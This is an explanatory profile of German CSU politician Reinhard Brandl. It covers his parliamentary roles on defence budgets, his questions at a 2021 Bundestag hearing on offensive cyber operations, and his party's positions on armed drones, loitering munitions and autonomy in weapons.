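# Reinhard Brandl on AI, digitalisation and defence technology for the Bundeswehr

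## Who is Reinhard Brandl, and what say has he had over the Bundeswehr's money?

Reinhard Brandl, born in Ingolstadt in August 1977, is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), a conservative party that contests elections only in Bavaria. He has represented Ingolstadt in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2009. The CSU's members sit in one parliamentary group with the Christian Democrats (CDU). The group was in government until 2021 and in opposition until 2025, and has led the government again since. Brandl has worked on both defence and digital policy, which now overlap a good deal. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany has borrowed heavily to re-equip the Bundeswehr, its armed forces, and part of the money goes into radios, networks, drones and software. Members of parliament influence such purchases mainly through committee work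 on the budget, and Brandl's part in that work has varied widely from term to term.

Brandl did his basic military service with the air force at Manching-Oberstimm in 1996 and 1997, according to his Bundestag biography, which is based on his own information. He then studied industrial engineering at Karlsruhe, took a second engineering degree in Grenoble, and was a doctoral candidate at the carmaker BMW from 2003 to 2006. The Technical University of Munich awarded him his doctorate in 2007, at the chair for internet-based business systems in its informatics faculty. He helped manage the family firm in Eitensheim until 2008 and worked as a consultant at the Boston Consulting Group in 2009, the year he entered parliament. His doctorate is thus on the business side of informatics, and nothing in the biography suggests that he worked on weapons or machine learning.

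His posts outside parliament reflect the same two interests. They give him contacts and a platform but no vote on public money. He chairs CSUnet, the CSU's working group on internet policy, and the supervisory board of AININ, a research alliance of universities and other bodies. He has been vice-president of the Association for Security Policy (Gesellschaft für Sicherheitspolitik) since 2019.

### How the Bundestag controls defence spending

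Germany's yearly federal budget has a numbered section for each ministry. The defence ministry's is Einzelplan 14, the regular defence budget. The government drafts it, and the committees then work through it. In September 2025, as the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 5. Sitzung* (2025) shows, the defence committee held a general debate on the section with the minister present and then went through it chapter by chapter. The budget committee has more power because it settles the changes on which the full chamber votes. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Haushaltsausschusses (8. Ausschuss)* (2025), it recommended that the chamber adopt the government's draft of the 2026 defence budget with a list of amendments. Five rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, signed the recommendation. A rapporteur is the member whom a group assigns to lead on one budget section or bill in committee.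 Most members of the committee will never read a defence contract closely, so the committee relies heavily on the few who do.

By established practice, any defence contract above 25 million euros goes to the budget committee before it is signed, even if the budget already includes the money. The defence ministry prepares the contract, the finance ministry submits it, the rapporteurs examine it and the committee votes. The committee can reject or delay a contract, which gives its members leverage over price, timing and risk. It does not negotiate with manufacturers and cannot order a different drone from the one in the contract.

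The threshold is low for military equipment, and rearmament has produced a large number of submissions. The defence ministry (BMVg) counted more than 100 in 2025, a record. It is fair to ask how closely a handful of rapporteurs can examine that many contracts in a year.

### From the interior budget to the defence budget

In his first term, from 2009 to 2013, Brandl held neither of the two posts that steer the CDU/CSU parliamentary group's line on military spending. A directory of the group lists Ernst-Reinhard Beck as head of its defence working group and Norbert Barthle as head of its budget working group.

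By the end of the next term he was a member of both the defence committee and the budget committee, according to a speaker profile from the Estonian think tank ICDS, *Reinhard Brandl* (2017). The profile lists his responsibility as the budgets of the Interior Ministry and the German security authorities, so the money he was responsible for was mostly for civilian security rather than defence.

The two roles came together in the 2017–21 term. In the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 40. Sitzung* (2019), the budget committee's agenda for 26 June 2019, Brandl is the first-named rapporteur on nine defence items, ahead of co-rapporteurs from the five other groups. Six of them were contracts needing the 25-million-euro approval:

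- an order of LUNA NG reconnaissance drones under an existing framework contract
- 14 digital radar processors and six operator stations for the Patriot air defence system
- 900 GMLRS guided rockets
- a fourth amendment to the contract for SARah, a system of radar reconnaissance satellites
- better vision equipment for the hull of the Puma infantry fighting vehicle
- a package to equip armoured infantry for NATO's rapid-reaction force in 2023

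The other three were the defence ministry's ninth report on its armaments projects, a briefing on the troubled repair of the navy's sailing ship *Gorch Fock*, and unplanned spending of up to 162 million euros on medium-range aircraft for the ministry's air transport wing. The aircraft money came from outside Einzelplan 14, so his brief extended slightly beyond the defence section.

Brandl had real influence in this role, because the CDU/CSU group was in government and he led for it on these contracts. Several of them were for the digital equipment and drones that later became central to the debate about the Bundeswehr. He was also a full member of the defence committee in March 2021, when it held a hearing on the military use of cyberspace. The description "budget and defence politician" fits him best in this period.

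The agenda shows which items Brandl was responsible for, but not what he thought of them. All the written submissions on those items are marked VS-NfD, "for official use only", the lowest German grade of secrecy. So an outsider can learn that he handled a drone order, but not what he asked about it or whether he wanted changes.

### The special fund of 2022

Brandl moved away from the defence budget shortly before it grew, and was the CDU/CSU group's spokesman on digital policy in the 2021–25 term. Three days after the Russian invasion of Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special fund for the Bundeswehr (Sondervermögen Bundeswehr), with 100 billion euros of borrowing for military equipment, held outside the regular budget. The constitution's debt brake limits how much the federal government may borrow, so the government proposed amending Article 87a, which deals with the armed forces,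 to exempt the fund.

Constitutional lawyers disagreed about whether this needed an amendment. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 13. Sitzung* (2022), the verbatim record of the budget committee's hearing on 9 May 2022, contains the main arguments. Joachim Wieland thought an amendment unnecessary because the debt brake already has an exception for extraordinary emergencies beyond the state's control. He thought a war of aggression on NATO's edge, with the Bundeswehr badly equipped, was plainly such an emergency. Christian Waldhoff did not think the conditions for that exception were met at all, and considered an amendment the right course.

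Waldhoff objected that the draft for the special fund required no concrete repayment plan, whereas a government that uses the emergency exception must adopt one. Waldhoff wanted the constitution to require repayment within 20 years.

Christian Haase raised a different worry for the CDU/CSU group. Scholz had promised armaments, but the draft amendment referred only to strengthening the country's "alliance and defence capability", which could cover much more than armaments. Ulrich Hufeld, a law professor at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, replied that the fund should be seen as a separate investment budget. He roughly estimated that running costs and personnel take up 80 percent or more of the regular defence budget. He suggested writing into the constitution that the fund was for equipment alone.

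Brandl had no visible part in this. Ingo Gädechens was the group's co-rapporteur on both bills, and Brandl is missing from the hearing's attendance lists, which cover members in the room, members on video and visitors from other committees. Together, these facts show that the file had passed to someone else, though absence from one hearing would mean little by itself.

On 3 June 2022 the Bundestag adopted the amendment, which allows the federation to borrow up to 100 billion euros, once, outside the debt brake. Constitutional amendments need two thirds of all members, which meant 491 votes in a chamber of 736, and the three governing parties had 416 seats. The CDU/CSU group could have blocked the fund from opposition. In a paper on procurement, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion (2025) recalled that it had supported the fund, but how Brandl himself voted is not established. In the same paper, the group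 criticised what the government then did with the money and warned of a gap in the Bundeswehr's finances in 2028, once the fund had run out.

A parliamentary panel monitors the spending. The Bundestag appoints it each term under the act that set up the fund, and the current panel dates from June 2025. The motion that created it, *Einsetzung eines Gremiums gemäß § 5 Absatz 4 des Bundeswehrfinanzierungs- und -sondervermögensgesetzes* (2025), gives it nine members, all from the budget committee, and requires the defence ministry to brief it regularly on everything to do with the fund. The panel is advisory, but the power to stop a contract stays with the full budget committee.

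Brandl is not among the recorded CDU/CSU nominees for this panel. The Bundestag's *Wahl eines Mitglieds des Gremiums gemäß § 5 Absatz 4* (2024) shows that the group nominated Franziska Hoppermann in February 2024, and the Bundestag's *Wahl von Mitgliedern des Gremiums gemäß § 5 Absatz 4* (2025) lists its three nominees as Melanie Bernstein, Andreas Mattfeldt and Florian Oßner. The first panel was formed in September 2022, and it is unclear whether the group offered Brandl a place on it.

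On the day it nominated Hoppermann, the group also proposed Brandl for the Vertrauensgremium, according to the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Vertrauensgremiums gemäß § 10a Absatz 2 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung* (2024). This confidential panel approves the spending plans of the federal intelligence services. The Bundestag's *Einsetzung des Vertrauensgremiums gemäß § 10a Absatz 2 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung* (2025), which set the panel up again for the following term, assigns it three budget items. One of them, in Einzelplan 14, pays for the Bundeswehr's counter-intelligence service.

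The nomination suggests that Brandl had not entirely left budget policy for digital policy. The Federal Budget Code requires the panel's members to come from the budget committee, so he presumably still had some kind of seat there in 2024. But the panel's remit covers the intelligence services, not military equipment such as tanks, radios or drones.

### More money and a different job

In March 2025 the Bundestag changed the rules on defence borrowing again, this time permanently. It amended the debt brake so that defence spending counts against the borrowing limit only up to one percent of gross domestic product. The government may finance anything above that with debt, without a ceiling. The exemption also covers civil protection, the intelligence services, information technology security and aid to states under unlawful attack. Brandl's vote on this amendment is not established either.

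The effect is clearest in the 2026 figures. The *Finanzielle Ergebnisse der Beratungen des Haushaltsentwurfs 2026 im Haushaltsausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages*, a summary of the budget committee's results, gives the one-percent threshold as 43.29 billion euros. The ordinary borrowing limit was 40.39 billion, made up of the basic allowance of 15.15 billion, 15.60 billion because the economy was weak, and 9.64 billion to adjust for financial transactions such as loans. The committee's budget used this limit in full.

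The regular defence budget for 2026 is 82.69 billion euros, which is 39.4 billion above the threshold. Under the old rule, the government would have had to cover that excess through taxes or cuts elsewhere. The special fund adds another 25.51 billion, for a total of 108.2 billion euros.

The main check on this spending used to be that projects had to compete for a limited sum. Now that borrowing for defence is open-ended, control depends more on the people who examine the contracts. Brandl is not one of the leading figures among them. Mattfeldt signed the budget committee's recommendation on the 2026 defence budget as the CDU/CSU group's rapporteur, and Thomas Erndl had the same role in the defence committee. Brandl also appears to have dropped off the group's list for the intelligence panel, since he is not among the five names in the Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Vertrauensgremiums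 gemäß § 10a Absatz 2 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung* (2025).

He has a managerial post instead. On 5 May 2025 the CSU's members of the Bundestag elected him their Parliamentary Secretary. The job is in parliament, although the title sounds like a government office. He organises the members' daily work, makes sure they turn up for votes and negotiates the agenda with the other groups. He also sits on the Council of Elders, which plans the Bundestag's business. He therefore hears early about most things and can help a bill along or let it wait. But he has no formal role in any particular radio or drone contract beyond that of an ordinary member, and the budget committee can approve the purchase without him.

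## What has he said about digitalising the Bundeswehr and about its cyber capabilities?

The best evidence of Brandl's views on military cyber operations comes from a public hearing of the defence committee on 15 March 2021. The committee wanted to know when German and international law allow the Bundeswehr to carry out offensive cyber operations, meaning intrusions into another party's computer systems to spy on, disrupt or disable them. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 80. Sitzung* (2021), the verbatim record, contains sixteen questions from Brandl to four of the seven experts. Most are requests for information, and he added his own opinion to only a few.

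Henning Otte, who opened for the CDU/CSU group, wanted Germany to catch up with other countries and to treat protection, defence, attack and deterrence in cyberspace as it does on land, at sea and in the air. Brandl spoke next and neither repeated this position nor distanced himself from it.

### Preparing for an attack

Brandl first asked Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who commanded the Bundeswehr's cyber and information branch, how Germany would defend itself if another state had beyond doubt attacked it by cyber means, and how conventional and cyber weapons would complement each other. Daum said the Bundeswehr would protect its own networks, while the interior ministry would deal with attacks on civilian infrastructure. On request, soldiers could help with firewalls or forensic work under Article 35 of the constitution, which lets public authorities assist one another. Daum saw no role for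 a counter-attack.

Brandl pointed out that this answer applied to peacetime, and asked about a state of defence, the constitutional term for when Germany is under armed attack. Daum said the Bundeswehr could then take offensive measures if it had the skills and a way into the enemy's systems. Brandl noted that many of the Bundeswehr's main weapons would be used only in such a war, and asked what its cyber branch would need to keep ready. Daum replied that it would need tools and trained people, and added that Germany could also answer a cyber attack with conventional forces, against quite different targets.

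In these questions, Brandl treats cyber forces much like tanks, as something a country keeps ready for a war it hopes to avoid. The questions suggest that he leans towards the Bundeswehr acquiring offensive tools, but he did not say that it should.

In Brandl's view, the line between internal and external security is blurring in cyberspace, so Germany will have to adjust the division of tasks between its authorities to some extent. He asked Daum what the Bundeswehr could do best. Daum replied that its skills might not differ much in quality from those of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the civilian cybersecurity agency, but that it could provide more people.

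### Who did it?

Brandl doubted that attribution, or establishing who is behind a cyberattack, was as great a technical problem as people usually claim. In the cases he had followed closely, including the attack on the Bundestag's network, investigators had identified the attackers with some effort. He suspected that governments often do not want an attribution, because without one they can more easily respond mildly or not at all and so avoid being drawn into an escalation.

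He put this to Robert Koch, a naval officer and computer scientist at the defence ministry, who agreed on the technical part but did not comment on the political motive. Koch said attribution is possible in many areas with enough time and effort. Attackers do plant false clues, and leaked CIA documents describe software built for that purpose. But complex code reflects the habits of the people who wrote it, and in highly specialised fields only a few people could have written it. When Brandl asked whether the Bundeswehr had the capacity for attribution, Koch said it had well-trained forensic staff but did not currently have that task.

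Elmar Padilla, of the Fraunhofer research institute for communication and information processing, was less confident. He told the committee's chairman that attribution rests on something like circumstantial evidence, including who benefits. Attackers route their traffic through long chains of machines, and unmasking them often requires offensive tools. Sven Herpig, of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, said Germany had no political process for deciding whether to name an attacker publicly and how to respond. This gives some support to Brandl's suspicion, though it does not prove that ministers preferred not to know.

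### When may Germany respond with force?

International law allows self-defence against an armed attack, but it is unsettled when a cyber operation counts as one. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a professor of international law, said states agreed only that a cyber operation is a use of force if its physical effects are comparable to those of conventional weapons, and an armed attack if those effects are severe enough. An operation that hits "critical infrastructure" does not automatically qualify, because states define that term differently and often with crime in mind. Espionage does not violate international law.

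Below this threshold a state may still take countermeasures against a continuing breach of its rights. If it cannot identify the attacker, it can act only under a narrow exception for emergencies that threaten its essential interests. Retaliation is unlawful. Alexander Neu of the Left party cited the attack on the Bundestag, which he said had taken more than a year to attribute. Heintschel von Heinegg replied that after a year without further attacks there would be hardly any room for countermeasures. This complicates Brandl's point about attribution, because a government willing to name the attacker may still get its evidence too late to act on it.

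Brandl asked Heintschel von Heinegg about two difficult cases. One was whether a foreign state is responsible for "patriotic hackers", who serve its interests without visible orders from it, if it merely approves of their conduct. Heintschel von Heinegg answered that the state is responsible only if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own, for instance by making demands based on it.

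The other case was an attack launched from a server in an uninvolved country. Heintschel von Heinegg said Germany could act against the server if that country was unwilling or unable to stop the attack, but had to inform the country first. Brandl asked whether that meant repeated warnings and a deadline. Heintschel von Heinegg said one notice was enough, and none was needed if the country already knew or should have known about the attack. Britain considers prior notice unnecessary in cyberspace.

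Eckhard Gnodtke, a colleague from the CDU/CSU group, later asked the same expert both questions in almost the same words. The two were probably working from a shared list, so these questions are weaker evidence of Brandl's own concerns than his remarks on attribution are.

### Reconnaissance and the parliamentary mandate

A missile will probably work when fired, but a cyber weapon may fail because the target has changed its software. Padilla told the committee that forces therefore have to study the target and prepare their access beforehand, sometimes in peacetime.

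Thomas Reinhold, a computer scientist and peace researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought this preparation was itself dangerous. Valuable targets usually sit deep inside a network, so an intruder has to go through other systems to reach them, bypassing protections and removing traces. Any of these steps can disturb a system, and outsiders cannot reliably tell what else depends on it. An owner who discovers the intruder cannot tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage. Reinhold expected much of the work to fall to the foreign intelligence service, the BND, and asked how parliament could supervise what would become permanent cooperation between the BND and the Bundeswehr.

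Julia Schuetze, a colleague of Herpig's, described the diplomatic side of the same problem. The BND may pass information to the Bundeswehr. If the BND breaks into systems in a country where the Bundeswehr has no mandate, and the target finds out, the German government would have to convince that country that it was not preparing an attack.

German law requires the Bundestag's consent, the parliamentary mandate, for armed deployments of the Bundeswehr. The experts disagreed about where in a cyber operation that requirement begins:

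- Herpig drew the line at breaking security. Scanning a system from outside, or downloading files that someone left unprotected, is information gathering. Guessing a password is intrusive reconnaissance and should need parliament's consent, perhaps through a simplified procedure. Schuetze agreed that intrusive work needed a mandate.
- Heintschel von Heinegg looked at the purpose. Preparing a specific operation requires a mandate, whereas building up general capabilities does not. He thought the distinction between intrusive and non-intrusive work of little use for judging an operation under international law, because spying is normally intrusive.
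- Daum considered the existing form of mandate sufficient. Mandates authorise forces and broad capabilities such as reconnaissance and "effect", and in his reading these include cyber operations just as they include tanks and ships.

Neu objected that the law on parliamentary participation dates from 2005 and refers to armed forces abroad, while a soldier can take part in a cyber operation from a desk in Germany. Heintschel von Heinegg thought such an operation would still need consent if it had physical effects. He said parliament could clarify the law but should avoid too much detail, because cyber and conventional operations are often hard to separate. Siemtje Möller of the Social Democrats (SPD) said an operation depends on surprise, and a public debate in the Bundestag could give it away.

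Daum's broad reading solves the secrecy problem, since members would approve "effect" in a region without being told which systems the Bundeswehr meant to enter. But it gives them little control over the part of the operation that worried Reinhold and Schuetze, which happens before any mandate exists.

Brandl did not ask about the mandate, although it was in the title of the hearing. He came closest in the second round, when he asked Daum whether cyber capabilities already played a role in deployments abroad. Daum said they did, but his examples were protective. They involved working out whether computer failures, radio interference and hostile information campaigns were coincidental or part of one plan. Brandl then asked about NATO and learned that Germany had told the alliance it was willing to contribute cyber effects, and that NATO would choose among national contributions through its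 normal process for selecting targets.

### Are offensive capabilities unavoidable?

Koch made the strongest case for offensive cyber operations. Even a well-built system remains open to attack, he argued, because defenders have to deal with known, undiscovered and deliberately planted flaws. Making networks more resilient helps, but it takes many years. A company can restore its data from backups after an attack and accept the delay, but a unit on the battlefield does not have that time, so the Bundeswehr must be able to act against the attacker. Koch added that cyber operations can be the least violent option, since temporarily switching off a power station does less harm than hitting it with a missile.

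Herpig did not dispute that such tools could supplement others in war, but he argued that they do not make Germany safer in peacetime, when nearly all attacks come from criminals and intelligence services. He knew of no realistic case in which breaking into the attacker's systems would have stopped an attack in progress. Koch and Herpig were partly talking about different situations, Koch about a battlefield and Herpig about a hospital or ministry in peacetime.

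They disagreed about how precisely cyberattacks can be targeted. Koch said that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, spread around the world but harmed only its target. Herpig answered that its makers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to keep it from spreading at all, and that anyone who found a copy could study it and reuse the flaws it exploited. Reinhold doubted that the Bundeswehr could be so precise, because the United States manages it by maintaining access to a vast number of systems in peacetime. He suggested that Germany consider a defensive posture, or at least publicly promise to leave certain systems alone, such as other countries' critical infrastructure.

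An attacker needs a flaw in the target's software, and whoever finds one can report it to the manufacturer or keep it secret for later use. Keeping it secret also leaves German users exposed. Koch opposed a strict duty to disclose flaws and wanted the state to weigh each case. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used a tool that had leaked from the American intelligence agency NSA, and critics often blame the agency's secrecy for the damage. But Koch pointed out that the manufacturer had already issued a patch for the versions it still supported, and that many users had not installed it. Some systems are also very hard to patch, because they run around the clock, need fresh certification after every change, or come from a company that no longer exists.

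Schuetze was concerned that offensive work could weaken Germany's own defence. She welcomed the Bundeswehr's programme for reporting flaws in its own systems, but said it had not settled how to handle the flaws it uses against others. She asked whether publicly known ones would be enough, and Koch's own evidence makes this a good question. If so many users fail to install patches, an attacker can often get in through a known flaw, and Koch conceded later in the hearing that this can work. The case for keeping flaws secret is then strongest for a few well-defended military targets. Herpig proposed a review of such flaws that would cover every German authority that uses them and, when in doubt, give priority to security at home.

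Brandl asked nothing about software flaws, and he did not speak in the third round. His position on disclosure, Koch's argument and the limits Reinhold proposed is therefore unknown.

### The 2026 law on active cyber defence

Five years later parliament did change the division of tasks, though the change concerned the police and the BSI. The government's bill (Bundesrat *Drucksache 323/26*, 2026) amends the laws on the BSI, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police to let them stop serious cyber attacks as well as investigate them afterwards. In *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, interior minister Dobrindt (2026) described the change as a switch from reconnaissance to active defence.

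All three authorities are civilian. The law still does not settle what the Bundeswehr may do in foreign networks before a war or when it needs a mandate, which were the main questions of the 2021 hearing.

The old dispute about attribution now also concerns civilian countermeasures. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, warned that attackers lay false trails, so countermeasures could hit uninvolved third parties. Brandl and Koch argued in 2021 that investigators can identify an attacker given enough time, but this does not fully answer Bitkom's concern, because the police would have to act while an attack is still going on. The Left party opposed the approach altogether in the motion *Gegen die Einführung von Hackbacks und offensiver Cyberabwehr* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026). A hackback is a counter-intrusion into the attacker's systems.

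The Bundestag passed the bill on 12 November 2026. The CDU/CSU and SPD groups voted for it, according to *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, then approved it, as dpa-AFX reported in *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). No statement by Brandl on the law has been found, and it is unclear how he voted.

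### Digitalisation and the army's radios

Brandl's known remarks on digitalisation in the wider sense are even fewer. In the 2021 hearing he asked Padilla whether German universities and research institutes had enough expertise to support cyber capabilities comparable to those of other countries. Padilla said expertise was the least of the problems, but Germany was poor at turning it into usable products. Brandl later asked how Britain and France managed this, but Padilla could not say. Brandl also asked what Germany could learn from Israel. Padilla said that Israel's industry, universities and armed forces work closely together, helped by conscription and the country's small size.

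Brandl's last question was about two new institutions, the Cyberagentur, which commissions research on cyber security, and the Bundeswehr's Cyber Innovation Hub. Padilla called the Cyberagentur a huge opportunity and advised members not to kill it by applying the usual procurement procedures. Brandl found this encouraging but did not say which procedures he would change.

Much larger sums go into ordinary military communications. The BMVg wrote in its digital report that command capability and digitalisation have a considerable share of the special fund. VBB (2025), the union of the Bundeswehr's civilian staff, explained that the constitution gives procurement to a civilian administration, whose office in Koblenz is responsible for equipment and information technology.

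The army's main project of this kind is D-LBO (Digitalisation of Land-Based Operations). Many army vehicles have carried analogue radios designed in the 1980s, which are suited mainly to speech. D-LBO replaces them with encrypted digital radios and connects these to computers with command software. A tank crew can then see on a screen where friendly units are and where others have spotted the enemy, and a headquarters can send orders as data. Without such a network, German units find it harder to work with better-connected allies.

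The programme is late, and much of the trouble has come from integrating its parts. The ministry ordered the new radios in December 2022. By the autumn of 2023, sets were arriving that the army could not use because nobody had arranged in time to install them in the vehicles. Each type of vehicle needs its own solution for power, space, cabling and antennas, and units cannot use their vehicles during installation. Trials with soldiers in 2025 then revealed problems with the software and its operation. The army missed its goal of equipping a division for NATO by that year.

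In June 2026 the programme received approval to spend roughly 2.4 billion euros on some 32,000 radios, or about 75,000 euros each if the sum covers nothing else. The purchase secures the supply, but the earlier delays arose after the radios had left the factory, so the number of vehicles with working radios is a better measure of progress than the number of radios delivered.

Brandl is not known to have commented on D-LBO, including its delays and the 2026 purchase, so it is unclear whether he blames the ministry, the industry or the procurement rules. He may well have dealt with the programme as a rapporteur in 2017–21, when it was taking shape, but he had moved to digital policy by the time of the large radio order in 2022. A speech or interview from those years could contain his view.

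## Where does he stand on drones, military AI and autonomy in weapons?

Brandl has no known statement on whether a weapon may choose and attack a target without a human decision. He is also not known to have commented on arming drones or on AI that helps soldiers pick targets, though he may have done so in a plenary speech or a regional press interview. The documented positions are those of his parliamentary group and his party, and his membership does not show that he agrees with all of them.

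His closest remark on these topics concerns FCAS, a French, German and Spanish programme to combine manned and unmanned aircraft, with full operation planned for 2040. In MRO Business Today's *historic meet to provide the next level of airpower*, Brandl, then a member of the budget committee, calls the Airbus site at Manching "a prime example of what Europe can achieve in defence" and praises its cooperation with the Bundeswehr. He supports European cooperation and a large employer near Ingolstadt, but does not say there what an unmanned aircraft should be allowed to do by itself.

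### Degrees of autonomy

To attack with a drone, someone has to find an object, identify it, judge whether it is a lawful target, decide to attack and steer the weapon to it. Software can take over some or all of these steps. With a simple drone, a pilot does everything over a video link. With more advanced models, the pilot marks a target and the software follows it, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts the link in the last seconds. With the most autonomous drones, soldiers choose an area and a type of target before launch, and the software does the rest.

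Autonomy in weapons means the ability to find, select or attack targets without a human decision at that step. A politician can therefore support automatic tracking and still oppose automatic target selection. The difference matters most for loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead, circle over an area and then dive onto a target.

### The long dispute over armed drones

The CDU/CSU group has wanted armed drones for more than a decade. In 2013 the CDU defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, called buying them sensible on security, alliance policy and technological grounds, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Militärische Drohnen-Strategie der Bundesregierung*. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2013) warned of a new arms race and a trend towards increasingly autonomous systems. It wanted a broad public debate before any purchase and accused de Maizière of ignoring arms control.

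The two sides then governed together and agreed to examine the matter first. Forum DL21's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020) contains the relevant passages of their coalition agreements, both signed by the CSU. In 2013 they promised to study the legal, security and ethical questions before buying new kinds of weapons, especially unmanned combat aircraft. In 2018 they agreed to lease the Israeli Heron TP drone as a stopgap and to let the Bundestag decide separately on arming it, after a detailed legal and ethical assessment. They also rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and called for a worldwide ban on them.

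The lease covered an unarmed version of the Heron TP. The BMVg explained in answers to questions from the public that the Bundeswehr would still have to buy and certify the weapons and train the crews if the Bundestag decided to arm the drone.

The budget committee approved 140 missiles on 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The decision initially covered the Heron TP drone and included training, maintenance and simulation, according to the questioners' introduction to the Bundesregierung's *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*. In *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, Frei (2022) welcomed the decision on behalf of the CDU/CSU group, arguing that armed drones would often protect soldiers better, but complained that the governing parties had coupled their approval with a declaration of mistrust in the Bundeswehr.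 It is unclear whether Brandl took part in the vote.

A crew on the ground controls the Heron TP and decides when to fire, so the approval of armed drones for Germany did not settle how much autonomy a drone may have.

### The motion for a "drone army"

Two years later the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, then in opposition, asked for far more in its motion *Aufbau einer Drohnenarmee* (14 May 2024). It argued that drones had made large advances by tanks and infantry almost impossible in Ukraine, because each side sees the other's movements at once and responds with artillery or one-way attack drones. Ukraine was using up to 10,000 drones a month. The group said Germany had five, none of them armed, and that these were too few for reconnaissance.

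The group also described weak defences against drones at home. Reported sightings of drones over or near Bundeswehr sites rose from nine in the last months of 2021 to 172 in 2022 and 446 in 2023. The Bundeswehr had brought down only one of these drones.

The group saw AI as the next stage, with swarms that classify, recognise and attack targets autonomously. It acknowledged that sensors and onboard computers were still too weak, and that the data link between a drone and a database of reference images was too slow. But it expected that sudden advances could remove these limits at any time, and that defence against drones would no longer work without AI.

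The motion contains 21 demands, all subject to the money available in the budget:

- a new branch for unmanned systems and drone defence, and a "drone army" serving land, air and sea forces, with staffing and structure based on Ukraine's experience
- the means to fight drones in every combat unit from platoon size upwards, and basic training for all soldiers in using and repelling drones, including loitering munitions
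- guaranteed orders for manufacturers, especially German ones, a reserve of basic hardware and spare parts, and support for research and start-ups
- investment in reconnaissance and attack drones for air, land and water, from tiny models to high-altitude aircraft, and in technologies such as AI, swarms and autonomy
- protection of all components against hacking, and parts only from NATO countries or states with equivalent status
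- drone defence with jamming, lasers and machine learning, supported by the Bundeswehr's own high-performance computers and image database
- clear rules on who may stop a drone over Germany and who is liable for damage when one is shot down
- a drone doctrine, a legally secure answer to the ethical questions, enough procurement staff and updated military planning
- a stronger Drone Innovation Hub at the Bundeswehr's aircraft testing centre, and more joint work in NATO and the EU

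None of the demands requires a human decision before an attack. The closest is number 14, which asks the government to clarify ethical questions about automation, autonomy and "controllability" but doesn't say what the answers should be. The list of technologies includes cooperation between manned and unmanned systems, so the group was not proposing to remove people altogether, but it did not specify where they must make the decisions.

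In the 2013 and 2018 coalition agreements, the CDU and CSU agreed to an ethical review before buying armed drones. In the motion, they wanted work on the first 15 demands to begin immediately, so the ethical review would run alongside investment in autonomy. That may be reasonable when war has already changed the technology, but it gives the review less power to stop a weapon.

Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt signed the motion for the whole group, and Brandl is not a named signatory. He was the group's digital policy spokesman at the time, so he may have contributed to the passages on AI or computing, but there is no evidence either way. It is unclear what became of the motion. If the Bundestag did not vote on it, it lapsed when the term ended in 2025.

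### What the group asked the government

In the summer of 2024 the group pressed the government about a drone task force that the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking officer, Carsten Breuer, had set up in November 2023. The Bundesregierung replied on 11 October in *Erste Ergebnisse der Task Force „Drohne“* (2024). The task force had reported to Breuer on 28 June. It had concentrated on using small drones and defending against them, but had also looked at loitering munitions and at drones on land and at sea. Its measures included using more commercial drones, raising the numbers in existing projects, protecting Bundeswehr sites better and cutting rules.

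The government briefed the parties' lead members on the defence committee and did not intend to publish the report or submit it to the Bundestag. It also classified many answers as "for official use only", including those on current drone purchases and the use of drones from the Chinese maker DJI. It argued that publication would reveal the capabilities of the Bundeswehr and its allies, especially Ukraine. Members of parliament could still read the classified answers.

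The group asked more directly about AI in the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Rolle neuer Aufklärungs- und Wirkmöglichkeiten in der Bundeswehr* (2025), a list of questions dated 13 January 2025. It wanted to know:

- whether the Bundeswehr had drones that AI controlled or assisted
- how many armed drones of this kind, and how many loitering munitions, the government planned to buy by 2028
- where the Bundeswehr already used AI, for example in targeting or reconnaissance
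- whether it would arm the walking robots it planned to buy, and if not, why not

Question 33 comes closest to a position on autonomy. The group asked whether Germany would join an international agreement limiting autonomous weapons even if the United States, Israel, Russia and China refused. It also asked how, if so, the government would prepare the Bundeswehr to face Russia under those limits. The wording shows clear doubt about limits that bind Germany but not its main adversary. This differs from the 2018 coalition agreement, although a country can work for a worldwide ban and still refuse to accept limits before others do. It is unclear how the government answered.

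Brandl's name appears once in the document, in Question 50, about which civilian companies rent satellite communications capacity to the Bundeswehr. The question follows up on a written question he put to the government in 2024. Large drones often depend on satellite links, but his interest in communications doesn't show where he stands on weapons.

### Loitering munitions and a fleet of 100,000

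The Bundeswehr has since begun buying such weapons. In February 2026 the budget committee approved loitering munitions from the start-ups Helsing and Stark, and in April it considered a system from the established arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. Both purchases were subject to the 25-million-euro rule, and Brandl had no formal role in either decision.

How much control a human has over a drone depends on its software and the orders soldiers receive, as well as on the contract the committee approves. A manufacturer can add automatic target recognition in an update after delivery, possibly without a new contract for members to examine. A committee that wants a human to approve each target would therefore have to require this for later versions of the software too.

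In July 2026 the CSU's members of the Bundestag went further on quantity, calling in a draft resolution for a German fleet of at least 100,000 drones of all sizes, according to ntv's *CSU fordert Drohnenflotte mit mindestens 100.000 Flugfahrzeugen für Deutschland* (2026). They also wanted to oblige Ukraine to share its know-how with Germany, according to am Orde's report from their summer retreat, *Sommerklausur der Partei* (2026). Sven Kruck, head of the Bavarian drone manufacturer Quantum Systems, was a guest at the retreat and planned to show the members an interceptor drone.

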